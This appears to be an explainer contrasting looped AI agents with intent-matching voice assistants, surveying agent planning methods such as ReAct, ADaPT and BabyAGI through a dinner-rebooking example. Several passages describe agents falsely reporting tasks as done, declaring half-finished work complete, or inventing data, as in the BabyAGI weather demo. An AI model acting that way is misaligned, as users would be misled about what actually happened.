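# AI agents that set their own sub-tasks and questions, compared with single-turn voice assistants

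## How does an agent that sets its own sub-tasks differ from a single-turn assistant?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A person gives it a goal, the model chooses an action, and ordinary software carries the action out. The model then uses the result to choose its next action, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work like this. A transactional assistant instead matches each request to one action that a developer defined in advance, performs that action and waits for the next request. Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) both broadly worked this way when they came out. Amazon and Apple have since rebuilt them on language models, as Alexa+ (announced in February 2025) and Siri AI (in beta since September 2026), so each name can now refer to either the older or the newer system.

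An agent that sets its own sub-tasks differs from a single-turn assistant in where the steps between the instruction and the result come from. Both act on instructions in everyday language, and for a short request a user may notice no difference.

### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one pass, counting both input and output, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an engineer's account of how Codex works. A language model can't look anything up or change anything by itself, because it only produces text.

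Tool calls get around this. Developers give the model a list of tools (a web search, a calendar, a command line), each with a description and the inputs it needs. The model can then write a structured request to use one of them instead of an answer, such as a calendar search for "dinner" on Thursday. The request has no effect until another program, called the harness, acts on it. The harness passes text to the model, executes the tool calls, feeds the results back and enforces limits, such as which folders the model may change.

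In outline, the whole arrangement is five lines long:

```
context = instructions + list of tools + user's message
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a message for the user: deliver it and stop
    context = context + output + result of running the tool call
```

Each pass adds the latest request and its result to the context, so the model's next choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Everything from the user's message to that reply counts as one turn, which might include hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out. A long turn can therefore fill the context window. Codex deals with this by replacing the record with a shorter list of items. Since nothing in the five lines guarantees that the model will stop, developers commonly cap the number of passes, according to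 Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*.

The word "agent" has caused some confusion. The software developer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some systems one model sets the goal for another.

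Even engineers use the word "agent" for different parts of the system. Bolin sometimes means the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses the word only for the model and its prompts, and treats the harness as separate. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, an agent is the model and the harness working together. That last usage seems the most practical, because users always reach the model through its harness, and because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, which Chen and colleagues describe as a recurring finding.

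Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a much wider definition, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. This suits a study that had to count single tool calls across thousands of customers. Read loosely, though, the definition would also include a 2014 Alexa that sets a timer, so it doesn't distinguish the two designs, whereas the loop does.

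### A timer and a dinner

When a user says "Set a timer for ten minutes," a transactional assistant turns the sound into words, matches the words to the timer action, extracts "ten minutes" as the one variable the action needs, and starts the timer. A developer planned all of these steps in advance. Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills* mentions that timers are part of Alexa's built-in functionality. An agent with a timer tool would get the same result with one tool call and one closing message, which means two passes through a large model for a job that requires none. Anthropic advises developers to look for the simplest design that works, since agents tend to use more time and money to get better results, and an agent would not improve the result here.

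A user might say, "Move Thursday's dinner to a place that suits Ana's allergy, and tell everyone." This request leaves out most of the information needed to carry it out. An agent with access to the user's calendar, messages, a web search and a booking service might start with Thursday's calendar entry and find a table for five at half past seven, with the guests' names. The entry doesn't mention allergies, so the agent searches the messages and finds one in which Ana writes that she can't eat peanuts. It then looks for nearby restaurants and reads their menus. Suppose the best option has no table before nine. Nobody involved knew this when the user spoke, and the next step depends on it. The agent could try the second-best restaurant or ask the user whether nine is too late. It books a new table before cancelling the old one, so that the group isn't left without a reservation, then changes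 the calendar entry and writes to the guests.

The user did not explicitly ask for any of these steps, and no developer wrote an instruction to find out what Ana is allergic to. A sub-task is a piece of work that the agent defines to reach the goal. A self-generated question, such as "What is Ana allergic to?", is one that the agent must ask some source because the goal depends on the answer.

A transactional assistant would probably match the same sentence to the closest predefined action, perhaps rescheduling a calendar event, and ask for the new time, or it would apologise. A developer could well have defined one action for reading out Thursday's events, another for finding restaurants and another for sending a message, and the user could request them one after the other. But the user would then have to plan the steps and carry the result of each request over to the next.

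### Who writes the steps, and when

A developer writes a transactional assistant's sequence of steps before anyone makes a request, whereas an agent's model writes the sequence during the task. Most of the practical differences follow from this. The developer of a timer can read and test the whole sequence before release, but the steps for moving the dinner don't exist until the agent produces them, and they may differ the next time.

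The number of possible sequences also grows very fast as an agent makes more calls. Amazon limits an Alexa skill (an add-on that gives the assistant new abilities) to 250 intents, which are actions defined by the developer, and a patient team could test every one. An agent with only ten tools has 100,000 possible chains of five calls, not counting the different inputs each call can take. One of those tools may be a command line, as in Codex, which lets the agent use the computer's other programs.

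A system that uses a language model is not necessarily an agent. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which language models and tools follow "predefined code paths". A developer could write a workflow for moving dinners that reads the calendar entry, looks up allergies on the guests' contact cards, searches for restaurants, books one and sends the messages. A language model might do every step well. But if Ana's allergy is mentioned only in a message from last spring, the workflow won't look there unless the developer included that step. An agent can add the step itself when it finds no allergy information on her contact card.

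The line between workflows and agents is blurry. Anthropic's list of workflows includes one in which a central model breaks the task down and hands the pieces to other models, so the sub-tasks depend on the input, much as they do in an agent. Developers of agents also fix some things beforehand, such as which tools the agent has, what it may access, and how long it may run. It's probably best to ask whether the developer or the model chose each step, and one product can contain both kinds.

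The user also chooses some of the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and divided the decisions in them into planning (the aim, the general approach and when the work is finished) and execution (the details of the code, files and commands). Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took around ten actions per prompt on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. The average was about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

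These figures come from the company that sells the product, a language model did the sorting, and they cover coding sessions in which a person was present. Still, in coding at least, people mostly say what they want in some detail and let the agent decide how to do it. This is a useful corrective to the idea that an agent receives a goal and then works alone. The dinner request leaves more of the "what" to the agent, since the user never says which restaurants would be acceptable.

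### Voice, turns and language models

An agent that sets its own sub-tasks differs from a single-turn assistant in where the steps come from. Siri and Alexa were also spoken to, answered briefly and did not run on large language models, while the best-known agents are used through a text window and do run on them. But any of these features could change without changing the source of the steps.

Either design can use speech. Speech recognition turns the user's speech into text before the system processes the request, and speech synthesis turns the reply back into sound. A person could say the dinner request aloud to an agent. A text box on a bank's website may recognise only twenty typed requests, which makes it a transactional assistant without a voice.

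The number of turns is also a poor guide, despite the common label "single-turn assistant". An agent can work through the entire dinner task in one turn, while a scripted voice exchange can take several. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* describes a trip-planning skill with three variables, called slots: the departure city, the destination and the date. If the user leaves one out, Alexa asks for it, and the developer can also have Alexa validate the answers and read them back for confirmation. The exchange may run to half a dozen turns and sound like a conversation, but the developer has specified every question in it, and the result is three filled slots.

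A language-model chatbot that answers once is not an agent, however good the answer. Asked to move the dinner, it could write sensible advice on choosing a restaurant for someone with an allergy, but it would not move the dinner. Software that works out its own steps existed before language models. Classical planning programs such as STRIPS (1971) searched for a chain of actions that would achieve a stated goal, and treated the conditions that a useful action required as sub-goals. Later examples came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward. In feudal learning, from the early 1990s, higher levels set tasks for lower ones. In the options framework of 1999, a learner can choose a whole routine with its own stopping condition as if it were a single action.

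### The two designs side by side

| | Transactional assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the steps | A developer, before release | The model, during the task |
| Range of possible actions | The actions that developers have defined, one per request | Any sequence of calls to the available tools |
| State kept | The variables of the current request | The goal, the tool calls so far and their results, within the context window |
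| Stopping rule | The action has run, or an error has come back | The model writes a message and no tool call, or the harness reaches a limit |
| Typical duration | Seconds | Often under a minute, sometimes hours |
| What a failure looks like | A wrong action or an apology, usually at once | A plausible report of work that is wrong or incomplete |

Amazon's rules for connected devices suggest how short a voice assistant's transactions normally are. Alexa waits up to eight seconds for a device's software to respond, according to Amazon's *Alexa.Response Interface 3*, though some requests have a tighter limit and slow devices such as locks can ask for more time. Claude Code has no comparable limit, but most of its turns are short too, with a median of about 45 seconds according to Anthropic. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. That threshold was 25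 minutes in late September 2025, and it fell slightly after early January. Elapsed time is a rough measure, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

An agent may end its turn before the work is done. When Anthropic sorted the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Requests for missing passwords or access made up 12%. An agent that asks whether nine o'clock is too late for dinner has also stopped for the user's input, and the answer starts a new turn with the earlier record still in the context.

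The last row of the table matters most for anyone who relies on these systems. When Alexa confirms that a light is on, it is relaying a report from the device. Amazon's rules require the device's software to send a success message once the action has gone through, and an error message if it has not. An agent's closing message is text that the model writes, and nothing in the loop forces that text to match what happened. Anthropic's testing guide gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Chen and colleagues list similar failures on long tasks, including agents that declare a half-finished job done and agents that drift away from their original goal.

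Tool results are the main protection against this because they give the model information from outside its own text, but they protect only the steps the agent thinks to check. If Alexa sets a timer for two minutes instead of ten, it usually says "two minutes" and the user corrects it. An agent, by contrast, might find a message about a different Ana, who avoids dairy. It may then pick a dairy-free restaurant, book it, cancel the old table and write to all the guests. Each of those later steps can succeed even though the menu is full of peanuts.

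## How does a classic voice assistant carry out a request?

A classic voice assistant passes each request through a fixed series of programs that ends in code a developer has already written. Amazon still documents the older Alexa's version of this design on a page for skill developers, which it updated in October 2025.

### From the wake word to the reply

Suppose a user of Amazon's trip-planning skill says, "Alexa, ask Plan My Trip to plan a trip to Portland on Friday."

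The first word is the wake word. A small program on the device listens for it constantly. The device sends speech to Amazon's servers, where most of the remaining work happens, only after the program detects the wake word.

Speech recognition then turns the recording into text. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), an account of the system by Amazon engineers, describes a recogniser that combines a general statistical model of the language with a small grammar built from the skill developer's example sentences. Because of those examples, the recogniser in a travel skill should favour "Portland" over a similar-sounding phrase unrelated to travel.

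The next program chooses which skill or built-in feature will handle the text. Engineers call each skill or feature a domain. Here the choice is easy because the user has named the skill. "How can I bake an apple pie?" is harder because the user hasn't named one, and Alexa had over 50 recipe skills in 2018, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (2018).

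*A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), from another Amazon team, tests a two-stage way of choosing which domain should handle a request. For "play michael jackson", a fast program uses only the letters and words to shortlist classical music, pop music and video. A slower program then compares how each candidate would interpret the request, how popular the candidate is and how often this user has opened it. The classical music interpretation has no slot value, and the user has never tried that domain. The pop music interpretation labels "michael jackson" as a singer, and the user opens that domain often, so pop music gets the request.

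With 20 domains to choose from, the method picked the right one for 97.6% of test sentences. With 1,500 domains, it was right for 93.8%, compared with 81.5% for the fast program alone. The test used written text, so these figures exclude speech recognition errors. Alexa already had more than 25,000 skills by then. Amazon dealt with overlap between them mainly by having users enable a skill first and say its name, which Kumar and colleagues admit made requests sound less natural.

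Once the request has reached the trip skill, another program looks for the intent. The developer has defined one called PlanMyTrip and supplied example sentences such as "i want to visit {toCity}", in which the curly brackets mark a slot. Amazon's *What Users Say*, a design guide, recommends 30 or more examples for each intent and warns developers not to expect users to repeat them exactly. Part of the system stores the examples as rules, so a sentence that fits one is certain to be recognised. A statistical model handles other sentences, so "get me over to Portland" can still reach PlanMyTrip even though it isn't among the examples.

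The system also extracts the slot values. "Portland" goes into toCity, and a built-in slot type converts "Friday" into a calendar date. The fromCity slot is still empty. If the developer has made it required, Alexa asks, "What city are you leaving from?" and the user answers, "Seattle."

Alexa can now send the request to the developer's own service on the internet. Amazon's *Request and Response JSON Reference* specifies the format, which is JSON, a common way of writing structured data as text. Without its identifiers, timestamps and confirmation fields, the request looks like this:

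```
{
  "type": "IntentRequest",
  "dialogState": "COMPLETED",
  "intent": {
    "name": "PlanMyTrip",
    "slots": {
      "fromCity":   { "value": "Seattle" },
      "toCity":     { "value": "Portland" },
      "travelDate": { "value": "2017-04-21" }
    }
  }
}
```

The code that receives this is called the handler. Kumar and colleagues compare an intent to a function in a computer program and its slots to the function's parameters. The handler for PlanMyTrip might save the trip and send back a sentence such as "I've saved your trip to Portland," which Alexa reads aloud.

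The request that the handler receives has no field for the user's full sentence. If the user asks for "a cheap trip to Portland", the word "cheap" doesn't reach the handler unless the developer has defined a slot for it.

### Questions that a developer wrote

When Alexa asks about the departure city, it follows a dialog model, the developer's list of the slots the intent needs and the question to ask about each one. Besides asking for missing values and reading the whole request back, Alexa can check a single value ("Did you want to travel to Portland?"), according to Amazon's *Dialog Interface Reference*. It can also ask for a replacement when a value breaks the developer's rules, such as a travel date that has already passed. Alexa goes through the slots in the order the developer set.

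The conversation can still be fairly flexible. A user who hears "When would you like to go?" may reply with the date and both cities, and a well-designed skill will use all three. The developer's code can fill in a home city from an earlier trip and skip that question. After booking a flight, it can also switch to a second intent, offering a rental car and asking what size the user wants.

Alexa asks only the questions that developers have written for it. The Alexa skill PlanMyTrip won't ask whether the traveller has a visa unless its developer has added that question, even if the destination requires one. An agent can instead generate the question during the task, after reading the entry rules, and might look for the answer itself before asking the user.

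The skill also accepts only a limited range of answers. If the user says nothing or says something that matches none of the skill's intents, Alexa can repeat the question, but it closes the session after too many failures, according to Amazon's *Request Types Reference*. Kumar and colleagues say this simple kind of dialogue covers many uses but has clear limits.

### Routines

A routine lets one phrase start several actions. In the Alexa app, a user might set the phrase "Alexa, good night" to turn off the lights, lock the front door and set an alarm for seven. A time of day or a motion sensor can also start a routine.

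The user, not Alexa, divided the goal of going to bed into sub-tasks, perhaps months earlier, and Alexa works through the saved list. If the calendar shows a flight at six the next morning, the alarm will still ring at seven. An agent with the same three tools and access to the calendar might notice the flight, but it might also decide one night that the door doesn't need locking, which a routine will never do.

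### The older Siri

Siri also matched requests to predefined actions, but Apple kept more control over what those actions could be. SiriKit, which Apple introduced in 2016, let other companies' apps respond to Siri in a small number of domains, including messaging, payments, ride booking and workouts. Apple defined the intents in each domain and handled the language, while the app carried out the action. SiriKit had no domain for gardening apps, for example, whereas an Alexa developer could create an intent for planting tulips.

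Apple later relaxed this. From 2018, users could record their own phrase for an action in an app, or for a chain of actions they had built in the Shortcuts app, much like a routine. App Shortcuts, introduced in 2022, let developers supply the phrases, so users had nothing to set up. Each of these phrases has to include the app's name.

At a developer Q&A in June 2026, Apple engineers recommended App Shortcuts for a specific action with a memorable phrase. One recalled that commands to the earlier Siri "had to be very specific". With App Schemas, the newer way to connect an app to Siri AI, a language model interprets the user's wording.

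### Where the dinner request stops

Suppose a user says, "Move Thursday's dinner to a place that suits Ana's allergy, and tell everyone," and the recogniser gets every word right. The request involves a calendar entry, a restaurant and a message, but the pipeline sends it to only one domain. That domain may plausibly be the calendar, since people often ask to move Thursday events.

The closest calendar intent is probably one for rescheduling an event, with slots for the event, its current date and the new time. "Dinner" and "Thursday" fill the first two. The third is empty, so the assistant asks, "What time should I move it to?" The request stops there because the user wants a different restaurant, and answering a question about time won't find one.

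The result might be worse if the intent has a slot for the location. The assistant could copy "a place that suits Ana's allergy" into the calendar entry as if it were an address, then truthfully report that it had updated the event, even though it hadn't found a suitable place.

Better speech recognition or intent selection wouldn't fix this. A slot holds a value that the user provides or the developer's code can look up. "A place that suits Ana's allergy" describes a value that someone still has to find by learning what the allergy is and then reading menus. "Tell everyone" needs a second intent, and its message can't be written until the first part is finished.

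A developer who had foreseen the problem could write a MoveDinner intent with a required slot for dietary needs. Alexa would ask, "What can't Ana eat?", and the handler could search a restaurant database, change the booking and send the messages. If the user knows the answer, this might work better than an agent, which could find a message about the wrong Ana. But the next user might want a wheelchair-accessible restaurant, or one near the last train home. The skill can handle these requests only if the developer foresaw them too.

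### What the design does well

The same restrictions make the assistant easy to check, because a developer can review every intent before release and see which ones could do damage. A developer worried about accidental cancellations, for example, can make Alexa read the details back and wait for a "yes" before the handler cancels anything.

Testing is also quick. A developer can type in sentences and see which intent each one matches before writing any of the handler. After a change to the intents or examples, a full rebuild takes up to a minute, according to Amazon, and the developer can return to an earlier version if the new one works badly. Kumar and colleagues wanted training to take minutes rather than hours so that developers could test quickly, even though this limited how accurate the models could be.

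A simple handler runs the same steps each time it receives the same intent and slot values, but the earlier stages are less predictable. The ranking method that Kim and colleagues tested factors in which domains a person has used in the past 7, 14 or 30 days, so "I need a ride to work" could reach one taxi skill in one household and a competitor's skill in another.

The assistant is fast partly because it has nothing to plan. Each skill's models are also small enough to load over the network when a request arrives. Most of the delay this adds comes from the network, according to Kumar and colleagues.

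### What people used these assistants for

An early study suggests that short, predictable commands made up much of what people asked for. *Music, Search, and IoT* (Ammari and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with 19 users and the logs of 82 Alexa devices and 88 Google Home devices. The Alexa logs contained 193,665 commands from May 2015 to August 2017, and the Google Home logs contained 65,499 from September 2016 to July 2017. Music, searches and control of household devices were the three largest categories on both.

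According to further figures from Mozilla, whose researchers took part in the study, Alexa users gave an average of 18.2 commands on the days they used the device. About 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands controlled household devices, most often by switching lights on or off. Users asked for the volume to be turned down nearly twice as often as up.

These numbers are now old, and they come from early smart speaker buyers who agreed to share their logs. They also leave out requests that people would have liked to make but didn't. Someone who finds out in the first week that Alexa can't reorganise a dinner will probably stop trying, and their logs will then contain mostly requests for music and lights.

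### How it fails

About 11% of the Alexa entries and 17% of the Google Home entries in the logs were requests that the device hadn't understood or conversations that it had mistaken for commands. The two products record errors differently, so these rates may not be comparable. One user complained that "turn the light off" didn't work even when he said it to the speaker in his kitchen, so he had to ask for the kitchen light.

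If the assistant fails to understand a request, the user can rephrase it. The problem is more awkward when the assistant recognizes every word correctly but chooses the wrong intent. This is especially likely when the request fits none of the available intents, because a classifier normally has to choose from a fixed list. Developers therefore need a way for it to return "none of these".

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how well classifiers identify the intent of a request and recognize requests that fit no known intent. The team, from the conversational AI company Clinc, paid crowd workers to write requests of the kind people make to an assistant. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 requests that each belong to one of 150 intents and 1,200 that belong to none. The team used 1,000 of those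 1,200 for testing.

The researchers tried several ways of detecting out-of-scope requests. In one, they treated "none of these" as a 151st intent and trained the classifier on examples of it. In another, they rejected a request when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. In the table, accuracy is the share of ordinary requests that the system matched to the right intent, and recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that it rejected.

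| System and method | Accuracy on ordinary requests | Recall on out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|
| Google's DialogFlow, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 91.7% | 14.0% |
| BERT, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, 250 examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |

BERT, an early language model trained further for this task, was the most accurate on ordinary requests. Yet after training with 100 out-of-scope examples, it assigned about 600 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests to an intent that didn't fit. Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, detected the most out-of-scope requests but still missed a third of them.

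Out-of-scope requests are hard to recognize partly because they have little in common with each other and may closely resemble ordinary ones. "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" matches one of the 150 intents, while "create a contact labeled mom" matches none. More examples help, but they are hard to collect. When the team set out to gather out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of what the workers wrote qualified, because the rest fit one of the intents.

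The study tested 2019 classifiers on written requests, and did not test Alexa or Siri. The researchers also chose the proportion of out-of-scope requests in the test, so we can't use the results to estimate how often assistants took the wrong action in people's homes. Researchers still use the data to compare methods, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

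A developer can make the assistant more cautious by raising the confidence threshold, but it will then turn away more requests it could have handled. Larson and colleagues consider turning away a request the lesser problem, since an apology prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do. A wrong match gives the user an answer to a question they didn't ask, or an action they didn't want.

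## How does an agent turn a goal into sub-tasks?

An agent given the dinner request has to work out what to do first, rather than match the request to an existing intent. Since 2022, developers have tried four main ways of doing this. The model can choose one step at a time, write a whole plan before it acts, split a task only after failing at it, or work through a list of tasks that it keeps adding to. Current products mix these methods, and their models now learn much of how to plan during training.

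### One step at a time

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described a method in which the model alternates between writing down its reasoning and acting.

At each step the agent uses its context to pick its next action from a set A. For the dinner, A would contain every possible calendar search, message and booking. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is language, meaning any text the model could write. If the model picks something from A, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. If the model picks something from L, which the researchers call a thought, it joins the context without affecting the outside world or returning a result.

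Thoughts affect what the model does next because it predicts each output from the whole context, including the thoughts it has already written. After writing "I need to know Ana's allergy before I can choose a restaurant", it is more likely to search the messages than to open a restaurant guide. The sub-task is just a sentence in the context, and the model can revise it after any result by writing another.

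The team tested ReAct on PaLM, a Google language model, by putting one to six worked examples in the prompt. ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Thoughts helped less in two tests that involved looking things up in Wikipedia. The model answered 27.4% of one set of questions correctly with thoughts and 25.7% without them, and judged 60.9% of factual claims correctly with thoughts and 58.9% without them.

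*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could affect the results. The original ReAct results are therefore better evidence that a model can work in a loop than that its written reasoning makes it succeed.

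### Planning before acting

ReAct doesn't require the model to think about the end of a job before starting it. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix a related problem in arithmetic. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a problem had improved GPT-3's answers, but in a sample of 100 answers, 12 left out a necessary step. Their replacement prompt began "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem" and then told the model to carry out the plan.

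Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. It reached 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to list the variables and calculate carefully.

The model writes the plan and the solution in one answer, so it receives no new information between them. This is fine for arithmetic, where the problem contains everything the model needs. For the dinner, the plan would start with "find out what Ana is allergic to", and the model would then have to make up an allergy.

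*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, the planner, to write high-level steps and another, the executor, to turn each step into clicks and typing on a website. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the first step might be to open the Contributors section, and the second to identify and follow the person at the top.

A planner that has no information about a website tends to write steps that don't fit it. The team therefore started with recordings of successful runs and had another model, GPT-4o, infer the plan that would have produced each one. GPT-4o then generated 10,000 similar pairs of requests and plans, plus 5,000 resembling tasks the system had failed.

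The table shows results on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks. The executor has the same training data throughout, and each row from the third on adds something to the row above.

| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 23.6% |
| Trained on the benchmark's own examples | 20.6% |
| Plus plans from further recorded runs | 30.3% |
| Plus 10,000 generated plans | 39.4% |
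| Plus 5,000 plans aimed at its failures | 43.6% |
| Plus a new plan after every action | 53.9% |
| Plus written reasoning before each plan and action | 57.6% |

A bad plan was a lot worse than no plan. The executor completed 37% of the tasks by itself and less than 24% when it followed an untrained planner. Even after all the extra training, a plan that stayed fixed added only about seven points. Replanning after every action added another ten. (With 165 tasks, a gap of four points is about seven tasks, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.)

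A system that rewrites its plan after every action is closer to ReAct than to planning first, except that a separate model writes the thoughts. Erdogan and colleagues say that replanning this often is slow, and suggest that the executor could decide when it needs a new plan.

When an agent uses two models, their outputs can also conflict. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the planner and the actor both interpret the same view of the environment. If their interpretations differ, the software sends both models a list of the differences and prompts them to interpret the view again before the agent acts. The prompt doesn't indicate which interpretation is right.

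### Splitting a task only when it fails

It is hard to know in advance how finely to divide a task. Finding a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen might take one step or twenty. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, avoid guessing by letting the executor try the whole task first:

```
adapt(task, depth):
    if executor(task) reports success: return success
    if depth = maximum: return failure
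    sub-tasks, logic = planner(task)
    run adapt(sub-task, depth + 1) on the sub-tasks
    return success or failure according to logic
```

The planner usually writes three to five sub-tasks and joins them with AND or OR. AND means all must succeed, in order, and OR means one success is enough. If the executor failed to arrange the dinner, the planner might write "find out what Ana is allergic to AND book a suitable restaurant AND tell the guests". If the executor then failed to find out about the allergy, the planner could split that sub-task into "check her contact card OR search the messages".

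The team compared the methods using GPT-3.5. The third environment, TextCraft, is a game in which the player makes items from ingredients that the player may have to make first.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (ReAct) | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Fixed plan first | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| Split on failure (ADaPT) | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

A fixed plan helped in TextCraft, where recipes divide naturally into parts, but hurt in WebShop. Splitting a task only after the agent failed at it worked best in all three environments. On TextCraft's two-level recipes, this method succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for ReAct. On three-level recipes, the rates were 38.7% and 1.8%, and successful runs used more levels of splitting.

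ADaPT depends on the executor detecting its own failures. Prasad and colleagues found that the model's assessments of its success closely matched the true scores, but the test environments give clear feedback. An executor that found a message about the wrong Ana would report success, so the planner would never step in. A failed first attempt also does little harm in a game, but if the executor has already cancelled the old table booking when it fails, the agent can't simply start again.

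### The open queue

BabyAGI, which the venture investor Yohei Nakajima released in spring 2023, keeps a queue of tasks and adds new ones after completing each task. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which reimplements the program with LangChain's toolkit, contains the program's three prompts.

The execution prompt gives the model the objective, one task to do and the names of up to five finished tasks. The task-creation prompt gives it the objective, the latest result, the task that produced it and the open tasks, along with an instruction to create new tasks that don't overlap with the open ones. The prioritisation prompt contains the open tasks and instructions to put them in order and "Do not remove any tasks." Ordinary code runs the prompts one after another and stores each result in a database.

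The original program only wrote text about each task and couldn't act on anything, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Other developers soon connected versions of it to the internet. Suppose one of these has the tools it needs for the dinner request, which becomes its objective, and the first task is "Make a to-do list". Three cycles might go like this:

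| Cycle | Task | Result | New tasks | Open tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Four steps | Find out what Ana is allergic to; find a restaurant that suits her; book a table; tell the guests | 4 |
| 2 | Find out what Ana is allergic to | A message in which she mentions peanuts | Check how severe the allergy is; ask about other guests' allergies; research peanut-free cuisines | 6 |
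| 3 | Find a restaurant that suits her | Three possible restaurants | Confirm Ana's allergy; compare the menus; read reviews | 8 |

After three cycles, the agent had twice as many open tasks as after the first and still had not booked a table. In the third cycle, the execution prompt included the earlier task "Find out what Ana is allergic to" but not its answer, so the model had to search the messages again or guess. The agent then added "Confirm Ana's allergy" to the queue because the task-creation prompt listed only open tasks, which no longer included the original allergy task.

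Each cycle removes one task from the queue and adds any new ones the model creates, so the queue shrinks only when the model creates none. But the prompt calls for new tasks every cycle, and none of the three prompts includes a check for whether the objective has been met.

LangChain's own demonstration had the same problem. The objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco, and the number of open tasks grew from one to five to nine. The program had no source of weather data, so the model made some up. It gave the day's temperature range as 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit in the second cycle and 60 to 70 in the third. The run then reached the developer's three-cycle limit and ended without a weather report.

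Belcic and Stryker write in *What is BabyAGI?* that the loop ends when no tasks remain. But LangChain's code would keep looping with an empty queue if no cap were set. The README of *babyagi*, a copy of Nakajima's project, also describes an infinite loop.

Nakajima changed these parts of the design in later versions. BabyBeeAGI, from late April 2023, could stop when it had finished, according to Taskade, which makes project-management software. In BabyCatAGI, the model creates the task list only once, and each task can use the results of the earlier tasks it depends on, according to E2B's agent directory. This task list is close to a plan written in advance, unlike the earlier open queue.

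### The dinner in an interleaved loop

A ReAct-style agent with the same tools might work through the request like this:

| Thought | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I need the current booking and the guest list. | Read Thursday's calendar entry | Table for five at 7:30, with names |
| The entry doesn't mention an allergy. | Search messages from Ana | She can't eat peanuts |
| I need a nearby place without peanuts. | Search for restaurants and read menus | Two look suitable |
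| The first one has the better menu. | Check for a table for five at 7:30 | Nothing before nine |
| Keeping the time is probably more important. | Check the second restaurant | A table at 7:30 |
| I should book this before cancelling the old one. | Book the table | Confirmed |

The model generates each remaining step in the same way, from the current state of the whole job. The word "peanuts" stays in the context along with the message it came from, so the model doesn't need to look for it again. The model isn't instructed to produce more tasks, and it can end the loop by writing a closing message.

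Interleaving doesn't prevent repetition, though. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from ReAct and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Faulty reasoning accounted for 16% of wrong answers from a model that reasoned without tools.

AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, had similar trouble. Its agents had a starting prompt, a set of actions, a message history and a folder for files, according to Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, so they could in principle draw on earlier results. But they often got stuck in loops and ran for long periods without producing anything, Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*. Kahn pointed out at the time that these loops could be expensive because users paid for every call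 to OpenAI's model.

Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* attributes some of this to a lack of outside feedback. An agent could invent an impossible step and receive no signal to give up. The models probably contributed too. A language model continues the text it is given, so a record of the same search failing three times in a row makes a fourth attempt a likely continuation. GPT-4 had also learned mostly from human-written text, which contains few examples of someone recovering from repeated failed searches.

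### Are full plans better than single steps?

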